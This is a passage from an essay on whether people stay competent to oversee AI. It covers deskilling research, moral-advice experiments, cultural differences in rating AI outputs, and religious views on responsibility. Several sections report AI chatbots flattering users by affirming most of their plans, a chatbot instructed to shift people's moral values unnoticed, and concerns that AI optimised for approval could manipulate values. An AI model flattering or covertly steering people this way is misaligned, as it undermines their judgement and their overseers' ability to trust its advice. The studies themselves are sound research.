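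The best-known case is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused this, it reduced experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months.

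The doctors may not have lost skill. They did not choose at random when to use AI, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after its introduction. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, which puts the number of examinations without AI at 1,443, reports that some experts also blamed fatigue, because the total number of procedures had risen. Doctors who are used to having growths pointed out may also look less carefully without losing the ability to see them, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

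### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning can randomly assign who gets AI, so they are better evidence of cause. They also address Bainbridge's worry that later generations might never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

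The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and had not worked significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged at least 65%. But each group had between two and seven members, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, warns that the groups are too small to support conclusions on their own.

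Two studies of students suggest that people also know less about the code they have just produced when they had more help from AI. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a simple game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Students who used the agent produced more accurate games but understood them much less well. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI could not recall any line of their own submission 48 hours later, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it.

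By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who had asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had asked for finished text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had requested solutions instead of hints. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that all AI use erodes skill. The risk arises when AI does the part of the work that a person would have learned from.

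An employer can't easily see this from the work people hand in. Among the agent users in the study by Balepur and colleagues, novices submitted code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood it less. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that competitive programmers who use AI to replace practice can produce the same work as those who use it to improve practice, and that a contest that forbids AI helps to tell them apart.

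### Which skills does oversight still need?

Losing some skills does no harm. Few programmers can write machine code, because compilers produce it reliably, and software is no less safe as a result. Anthropic offers some evidence that ordinary coding skill is becoming less necessary too. In an analysis of sessions with its coding agent, people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. Knowing the subject the software was for still helped, although experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge.

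Success in that analysis meant that the person achieved their goal, with evidence such as passing tests or saved work. This is a fair measure of whether people can get software built, but a weaker measure of oversight, because it relies on one of the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe and could count the faulty security patch as a success.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate what a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Compilers also differ from agents, because they follow fixed rules and programmers do not have to judge whether each translation was wise. A skill is safe to lose when the machine is dependable and people can recognise its failures without that skill.

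Shen and Tamkin apply a similar distinction to programming. They expect remembering syntax to matter less, since an AI system or a search can supply it. An overseer still has to read code to know what it does, debug it to find out why it fails, and understand the underlying concepts to judge whether the design suits its purpose. Their quiz tested these three skills, and the AI users trailed the other participants most on debugging.

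*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, concludes that seniority does not reliably make people competent at working with AI. It also finds that shared conventions can help team members understand code they did not write, so a team may retain some of what an individual forgets.

Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy may lose the ability to spot growths unaided, which they need in order to oversee the AI. A doctor who has lost this skill can still reject a false alarm by looking at the place the AI has highlighted, but she is much less likely to notice a growth that the AI has missed.

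Bainbridge's concern about the next generation may soon apply to software. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy relative to technical knowledge. Today's senior engineers got much of their judgement from years of fixing their own mistakes. If other companies hire the same way, fewer people will get that practice.

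## Are people competent to supervise AI on moral questions?

Some AI researchers argue that people will always be better judges of human values than AI, even when they can no longer check its technical work, because a value that nobody holds is not a human value. This claim can mean that people know their own preferences, that they have authority over their own lives, or that they reason well about ethics. The first two can be true even if people don't reason well about ethics.

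Suppose a singer refuses throat surgery that would probably prolong his life, because it would end his singing. He knows better than his surgeon how much singing matters to him, and he is entitled to refuse even if he is wrong about how he would feel afterwards. An AI system might one day predict his choices very accurately, but the surgeon would still need his consent, even if the system correctly predicted that he would give it.

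A patient who can make decisions about his own treatment may still be bad at deciding which patients should receive scarce donor kidneys. He would have to weigh need, waiting time and the chance of success, and knowing his own wishes would be little help. His authority over his own body also gives him no authority over anyone else's. Most people who oversee AI are in a similar position, because the systems they supervise affect other people.

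People's moral reasoning has known weaknesses. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people used uncertainty about the effects of their choices as an excuse for selfishness, or picked whichever definition of fairness suited them. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad) discusses the more general challenge that if people hold a value because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, its origin gives them little reason to think it correct. Favouring one's own group over strangers may be one such value.

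### Comparing moral explanations by people and AI

People often rate AI's moral explanations above those of other people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about whether an action was wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a group of 68 undergraduates.

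Participants didn't know that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4 higher than the students on seven of ten measures, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Its largest lead was in intelligence, where it won on average about three more of the ten comparisons than the students did. There was no reliable difference in compassion. The actions were easy to judge, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The experiment therefore mainly compared how well people and GPT-4 explain familiar verdicts.

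Later experiments used harder cases from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 of these dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a first study, GPT's explanations had also beaten those of ordinary people by small margins. Scientific American reports that the team concluded language models have in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning, but that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results.

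Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in that comparison. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would matter less. Raters then chose the more useful advice without knowing who had written it.

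| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics scholars and clergy | 55.5% |

The online participants showed a reliable preference, but the experts did not. Only 11 experts made these choices, and their result is compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so it doesn't show whether people trained in ethics see merits or flaws that others miss.

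In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested how much the source of advice matters. Before seeing any advice, 73% of participants said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI. Among those who then read both pieces of advice, 53% preferred Appiah's when the sources were labelled, compared with 46% when they were not.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar split using older GPT-3.5 models. Their dilemmas included whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In dilemmas that involved direct personal harm, participants agreed with the models' answers more often than with people's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. Because participants guessed the source themselves, this could reflect prejudice against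 machines, or some may have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues is better evidence that the label matters, because they chose at random which participants saw it.

### Why approval does not show that advice is right

When a model and a physicist disagreed about a calculation, specialists could recheck it and find the error. Appiah's dilemmas have no agreed answers to check advice against. A high rating means readers thought the advice was good, but a reader who missed a flaw may give the same rating as one who checked carefully and found none.

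Asking experts would help only up to a point. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's judgments on sample cases. At best, it could predict what that ethicist would say. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about both general principles and individual cases.

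AI systems also give conflicting answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. It also asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

| Answers | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | o1-mini: yes | o1-mini: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
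| Push the man | 0.0% | 89.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

In the remaining cases, the models avoided a clear answer or refused to give one. Contradictory answers to the same question can't all be right, but each may come with a persuasive explanation. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in December 2022, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Its advice influenced people's judgements even though it was inconsistent.

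Readers may also respond to an answer's style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage in their experiment to style. Style is less likely to explain the results of Meincke and colleagues, who matched it across the answers they compared.

People may also rate AI highly because it flatters them. Maier and colleagues told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. Participants rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbot also affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%.

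When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised participants and named an amount, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. If an overseer asks such a model for a second opinion on a moral question, it may only restate her own opinion more articulately.

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people were more willing to let AI check compliance with moral rules than to let it make moral decisions, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motives. But an AI can be biased towards answers that please the person asking even if it has no motives of its own.

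The chatbot's advice had no detectable effect on how much people gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. This is some reassurance that people can admire an adviser without following its advice, although the chatbot had not been instructed to change anyone's mind.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did give a chatbot such instructions in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

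Two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower had fallen from an average of 7.5 to 6.8, and those it had tried to raise had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they would have shown little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but their study was small and needs repeating.

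### Moral choices without precedent

These experiments used familiar kinds of moral problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues that future overseers will also need to be good at philosophy. His post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering many very hard philosophical questions. One such question might be which kinds of artificial mind deserve moral concern, and how much.

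Dai compares human values to a machine-learning system that works well on data like its training data and fails on very different data. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances. Powerful AI could quickly give them choices far outside that range, and their reactions might be close to arbitrary.

Even a system sincerely trying to help could do damage. If it searches for whatever people approve of most, it may find options that exploit a weakness in their judgement, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Developers can easily measure whether an argument changed someone's mind, but have no comparable way to measure whether it should have. Dai therefore expects AI to become good at manipulating people's values before it becomes good at protecting them.

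Dai describes several routes to a good outcome:

- People could answer the important questions before building such systems.
- They could work out what makes philosophical reasoning sound and build that into AI.
- AI could learn to do philosophy from people.
- Humanity could halt technological progress and spend thousands or even millions of years on a "long reflection", perhaps with help from AI.
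- AI systems could accept correction from their users, and enough of those users could care about getting the answers right.

He thinks something could easily go wrong on each route because of human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating.

One reader objected that a fairly good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this, but thought it unwise to rely on it when the stakes were so high.

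### Can people take their time?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about the last route. In an exchange under Dai's post, he argued that overseers who worry about having their values distorted can tell the AI so, and that a system that accepts correction would then take care not to distort them. If asking a question might distort someone's values, the system could wait until it and its overseer had worked out how to ask it safely. On this view, people don't have to solve philosophy first, as long as they avoid irreversible mistakes and keep the ability to think.

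Dai replied that people may not have time to wait, because a system acting in a fast-moving situation might need guidance on many unfamiliar questions at once. Companies competing for customers will find it hard to refuse users who want risky things immediately. If a small group of careful overseers controlled the systems instead, the power might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this was a problem but thought it existed independently of AI.

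They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Shah thought it might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, but Dai expected companies to invest more in technical ability because customers pay for it. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a June 2026 interview, Dai was still discussing whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy but acknowledges that people generally can't verify the answers.

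Help with reflection also has to be the right kind. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that developers could train AI to help users reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral view. The chatbot in the donation experiment did little of this. It shared facts and reasons but openly challenged the participant's plan in almost no conversations.

Shah's reply is most convincing when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be permanent. A decision to create billions of artificial minds, for example, can wait for decades. The reply is less convincing for the hospital, which has to give its kidneys to someone this week. If it refused to choose, a patient would die.

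### Could people lose moral skill?

Postponing a decision helps only if people can still make it well later. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that they might not be able to. On her account, people learn moral skills by practising them, as they learn a craft. A nurse learns when to comfort a frightened patient and when to be blunt by facing that choice many times and seeing what happens. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, they may lose these skills or never develop them. Vallor called this moral deskilling, though she also thought technology could help people become more skilled.

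The evidence for her account is mostly indirect. Research on doctors and programmers makes it plausible that people lose abilities they stop using, but those studies could count missed growths or wrong quiz answers, and moral skill has no such measure. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. This shows a harmful effect on one judgement, but it doesn't show that repeated use weakens the ability to judge. A proper test would follow people who delegate moral decisions for months or years and compare their unaided judgements with those of people who don't.

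As with code, good work by an AI can hide its user's lack of skill. A manager could forward a thoughtful ethical assessment written by AI without being able to defend any of it.

### The moral capacities an overseer needs

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new night rota for a care home. The rota saves money and meets every staffing rule, but residents with dementia, who may not be able to use a call button, will wait longer for help. The agent has presented the rota as a scheduling problem, so the overseer first has to notice that it raises a moral question.

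In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue on conceptual grounds that oversight depends on recognising when a situation calls for ethical reflection. Most of the experiments on moral advice don't test this ability, because they give participants a problem that is already clearly moral. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared how well language models and people do it. The models generally did better than non-experts on standard cases, but several did worse when the morally relevant details were scattered among irrelevant ones. Newer models may have improved, but people could still add something on this task.

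If the overseer objects, the agent may reply that the residents won't remember the wait. She needs to be able to resist a fluent argument even when she can't immediately say what is wrong with it. In a discussion with Dai, a commenter argued that gut feelings are a safety check on reasoning, for example when a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people. But gut feelings have also sustained much prejudice. When an argument conflicts with a strong moral conviction, the overseer has good reason to look for a flaw and consult someone else before acting, but she can't assume the argument is wrong.

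The care home's overseer also has to tolerate uncertainty. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that uncertainty seems to be the competent position for now, because every theory about the nature of values is open to serious objections. Someone who finds doubt hard to bear may accept whichever answer sounds most confident. The overseer can act without settling how to weigh money against distress. She could try the rota for a week with extra checks on the residents who can't call for help, and should ask for much stronger reasons before she lets the home dismiss its night staff.

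## Do people from different cultures supervise AI differently?

People from different cultures might differ in how much control they want over AI and in which outputs they find acceptable. At the care home, an overseer from another culture might be content to let the agent set rotas without consulting her, or she might insist on approving each one but have a different idea of what the home owes its residents.

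Researchers have mostly surveyed the public about control over AI and, in separate studies, paid raters to judge AI outputs. Hardly any of these studies observe people whose job is oversight, so they show what people from different cultures want and how they rate outputs, but give only indirect evidence of how they would supervise AI.

### How much control do people want?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory that people in European American settings tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while people in Chinese settings tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and open to their influence. African Americans are familiar with both views. In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures of how a person and the environment should ideally influence each other, and the choices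 of the European American and Chinese groups differed as the theory predicts.

The main study covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about an imagined future system, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). They also chose one description of their ideal AI from each of nine pairs, two of which appear in the last rows of this table.

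| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (average) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (average) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted AI to set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese participants rated control as less important, and connection as more important, than European Americans and African Americans did. African Americans fell between the other two groups on connection but did not differ reliably from European Americans on control. All three groups still wanted some control, with average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

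The groups also differed least on control. Group membership explained 5% of the variation in ratings of control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the combined score on the nine choices. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant only about 65% of the time.

The samples were small, and the Chinese participants were younger and more often male, although the cultural differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They measured control and connection with one question each. The bigger problem for oversight is that participants were imagining their ideal AI. Someone who would let an ideal system act freely may still want to monitor one that makes mistakes closely.

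Larger surveys used different questions, so they are not replications, but some fit the finding about connection. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that the desire for humanlike AI was stronger in countries culturally more distant from the United States. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2023 survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries about handing four roles to AI. People were most willing to accept an AI companion, followed by a mental health adviser, a teacher for their child and a doctor. Willingness differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points, even after adjustment for factors such as optimism, anxiety and trust in online information.

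The differences extend beyond East and West. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes an analysis in which 62.5% of participants from sub-Saharan African countries would use an AI companion for everyday tasks, compared with 32.9% from Nordic countries.

People who want little personal control over AI may still want their government to control it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and China's was among the highest. When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, they picked those that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often overall. This preference was weakest in India and China,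 and in China it could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

The countries differed more over who should be in charge. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority to company authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves. Chinese respondents wanted national rather than international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

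Trust in government may be part of the explanation, since people who trust the authorities to restrain AI have less reason to insist on doing it themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. However, neither survey tests this explanation.

Experience with AI also differs between countries, and it can change quickly. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a consultancy survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, found that seven in ten considered human oversight essential. In the markets where AI use was most established, 24% had recently used AI that acts without human intervention, compared with 11% where it was least established. People in the most established markets were also more than twice as likely to have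 had significant training in AI. But experience does not always make people more accepting. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance in Switzerland fell as the technology spread.

Evidence on religion is thin. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) asked students about AI systems that manage employees. Both Muslim and Christian students leaned slightly towards a negative view of them, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the effect.

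### Do groups reject different outputs?

People disagree a great deal about which AI outputs are safe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that agreement among raters who labelled chatbot conversations for safety in the DICES dataset was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters' demographic traits only weakly predicted their verdicts.

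Few datasets can show whether culture accounts for such disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight suitable datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. One was a version of DICES with 119 raters from the United States and India. Another was PRISM, which had participants from 75 countries, but each rated their own conversation with a chatbot, so it can't show how two people judge the same answer.

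Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into cultural zones, using a map of countries that draws on the World Values Survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. They then measured how much of the stable difference in strictness between raters these zones explained. On average, the zones explained 5.1%, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together (5.3%). The figures were 7.6% and 7.4% in the DICES dataset, and 1.4% and 2.7% in PRISM. Adding culture to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets.

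Roughly 95% of the stable difference in strictness is between people from the same cultural zone, and about 5% is between zones. But this calculation assumes that a zone is equally strict about every topic. If one zone is harsher than another on blasphemy but more relaxed about violence, the two differences can cancel out, and the 5% will understate how much the zones disagree about particular outputs.

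In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to see less harm. The unexplained variation includes differences in personal outlook as well as carelessness and inconsistency, and these figures do not separate them.

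Which groups researchers compare also matters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters judged AI-generated images. Generation Z raters agreed with one another only slightly more than with everyone else (a ratio of 1.03), but the ratio for Black Generation Z raters was 1.38. A developer who chose raters only to cover a range of ages would have missed this stronger agreement within the subgroup.

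In the study by Li and colleagues, how important religion was to a rater did not significantly predict their harm ratings. But conservative raters were also more religious, so some of religion's effect may have shown up as an effect of political affiliation. Harm ratings can also miss what a religious rater dislikes about an answer. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that language models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lacked religious content, and asked 1,125 people from 14 religious categories where they would expect it. A believer may consider advice on forgiving a relative harmless but seriously incomplete because it leaves out prayer, and a harm scale would not record that objection.

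### What happens when developers pool the ratings

Suppose 100 people rate an answer. Of these, 60 belong to a group that accepts it at a rate of 0.9, and 40 to a group that accepts it at a rate of 0.2. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

so the answer passes by majority, although four in five members of the smaller group reject it. If the developer had recruited 40 people from the first group and 60 from the second, the pooled rate would have been 0.48 and the same answer would have failed. A decision about recruitment would have settled a question about values.

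The figure of 0.62 also doesn't show that groups disagreed, because it would be the same if everyone belonged to one group whose members each had a 62% chance of accepting the answer. Training on human feedback makes this worse. If raters split 62 to 38 between two answers, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the preferred one about half a point higher. A system that only maximises that score will then always give the preferred answer, including to the people who mostly dislike it.

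Saakyan and colleagues found real cases of this kind, including a social media comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. None of the eight raters from countries with secular, self-expressive values flagged it as offensive, while all five from more traditional countries did. Pooling the ratings gives five flags out of 13, so the comment passes.

In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, roughly 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by one cultural group but not by the others. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because an item could qualify on the votes of only three people from a group. If three raters each have a 30% chance of flagging an item, at least two will flag it 22% of the time. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

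A weak group difference can reverse a verdict when opinion is closely divided, so these percentages are compatible with the small share of variation that group membership explains. In the example with 100 raters, group membership explains half of the variation in verdicts, far more than in real data. If it explained only 5%, the same pooled rate of 0.62 could come from acceptance rates of 71% in the larger group and 49% in the smaller one, and the smaller group would still narrowly reject the answer.

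### Separate models, vetoes and deliberation

A developer could train a separate model for each community. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a test in which Kumar and colleagues adapted models to particular Reddit forums, whose members preferred the results. In the example with acceptance rates of 90% and 20%, separate models would give 86 of 100 people the decision they favour, compared with 62 under pooling. With rates of 71% and 49%, the figure would rise only from 62 to 63, because each community is so divided internally. Most real disagreement is closer to the second case, so there is a stronger argument for adapting models to individuals. Li and colleagues found that doing so significantly improved predictions of people's harm ratings.

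Separate models also leave minorities within a community subject to the majority's judgment. Saakyan and colleagues report another case, in which a post praised Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from one cultural group flagged it as hateful, but only one of five from another did. A model that followed the second group would allow such posts, and gay people in that group's countries would face the consequences.

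A second option is to require support in every group, which would block the answer that 80% of the smaller group reject. The social network X uses a related rule for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X identifies these people from their past ratings, so it doesn't need data on anyone's nationality or religion. The drawback is that most proposed notes never appear.

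Letting any one group veto an AI's output would lead to more refusals, some of them accidental. Suppose 70% of people in each of eight groups would accept an answer, and the developer asks ten people from each group. There is a 73% chance that at least one group won't produce a majority in favor. Larger samples reduce this risk but cost more, and AI can't yet stand in for the extra raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models as substitutes for people from different cultures. Only one of the three test datasets covered all four cultural groups, and on that dataset the models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". They were more useful for picking out disputed items to send to human raters. Rejection by one group is therefore better treated as a reason to review the answer again than as an automatic veto.

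Developers can also ask the public to agree on principles before anyone rates an answer. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the resulting rules. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The procedure can therefore produce a working model, but everyone who took part lived in the United States, so the experiment does not show that people from countries with very different values would agree on the rules.

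People from different cultures might name the same value and mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants said they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most popular value, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some participants took truthfulness to mean that claims should come with sources, others that the AI should defer to experts, and a few that it should voice unpopular opinions. Participants openly disagreed about safety restrictions, which some requested and others rejected as censorship.

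Even if overseers agreed that an AI should be truthful, much of their conflict would remain when they applied that principle. If a user asks whether a traditional remedy works, one overseer will want to see clinical trials and another will want the view of a recognised healer. The people who write the principles can reduce this problem by ruling on sample answers as well as general statements, but then they have to settle many of the disputes that the principles were meant to avoid.

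## What do religious and philosophical traditions require of an overseer?

Religious and philosophical traditions have long had rules about who is fit to judge, what a person may never leave to someone else, and to whom the judge answers. The overseer at the care home faces all three questions when she decides whether to approve the night rota that saves money but makes residents with dementia wait longer for help. Most of the authorities she might consult wrote before scheduling agents existed, so someone has to work out how their writing applies to her case.

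### Catholic teaching

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of Church teaching) from May 2026, Pope Leo XIV accepts that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computing capacity. But in paragraph 99 he denies that they have a moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or bear responsibility for the consequences. He also contrasts their statistical learning with the way a person matures through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. On this view, only a human being can be fit to judge.

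This claim is more about responsibility than accuracy. The scheduling agent may predict better than any nurse which residents will need help at night, but in Leo's view it could never be accountable for leaving one of them on the floor.

In paragraphs 102 and 103, Leo warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit, public services or a person's reputation. He fears that an algorithm will decide who is worthy while nobody bears responsibility, and that people will find it hard to object to a verdict that looks neutral. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that AI must never decide to take a life or deprive someone of liberty, whether in war, the courts or health care. Setting the rota involves neither decision, although a slow response to a fall can kill. Catholics who accept both texts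 could still disagree about whether the agent may set the rota with a person's approval.

A reader commenting on Benanti's article objected that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows what souls do, so the difference sets no limit on what AI might become able to do. This is a good reason not to predict AI's abilities from theology, but it doesn't affect the claim that a person must answer for the decision.

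According to paragraph 105, answering for a decision requires that people be able to identify who must justify it, monitor it and remedy any harm, at every stage from design to use. The care home's overseer therefore shares responsibility with the developers of the agent and the managers who chose it.

Leo's most distinctive demand is that communities help set the standards for AI. In paragraph 107 he criticises alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, when the people who control AI also choose the values. A more moral AI, he writes, is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". In paragraphs 108 and 109 he adds that communities must contribute to oversight and do more than "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". He appeals to subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave decisions to smaller ones that are able to make them.

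At the care home, this would mean that before anyone configures the agent, residents, families and night staff help decide how long a wait is acceptable. Baum and colleagues had the overseer set the terms in advance, but Leo would give much of that job to the people who live with the result. He does not explain in these paragraphs how a community should decide when its members disagree. He is asking for wider participation in governing AI, but he is not making moral truth depend on the outcome, since the Church does not put its own doctrine to a vote.

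### Islamic trusteeship and public supervision

The Qur'an says that human beings accepted a trust, and it commands them to return what they hold in trust to its owners and to judge justly. In a well-known saying, the Prophet Muhammad compares everyone to a shepherd who must answer for a flock. An overseer who takes these teachings seriously holds her authority on behalf of others and answers for it to them and to God.

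Islamic law also has a developed theory of intervention, called hisba, which grew out of the duty to command right and forbid wrong. In many cities an official inspected markets for false weights and other abuses, and ordinary believers had a duty to object as well. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, set out when someone may intervene. The conduct must be wrong, happening now, and evident without spying, and qualified jurists must not disagree about whether it is wrong.

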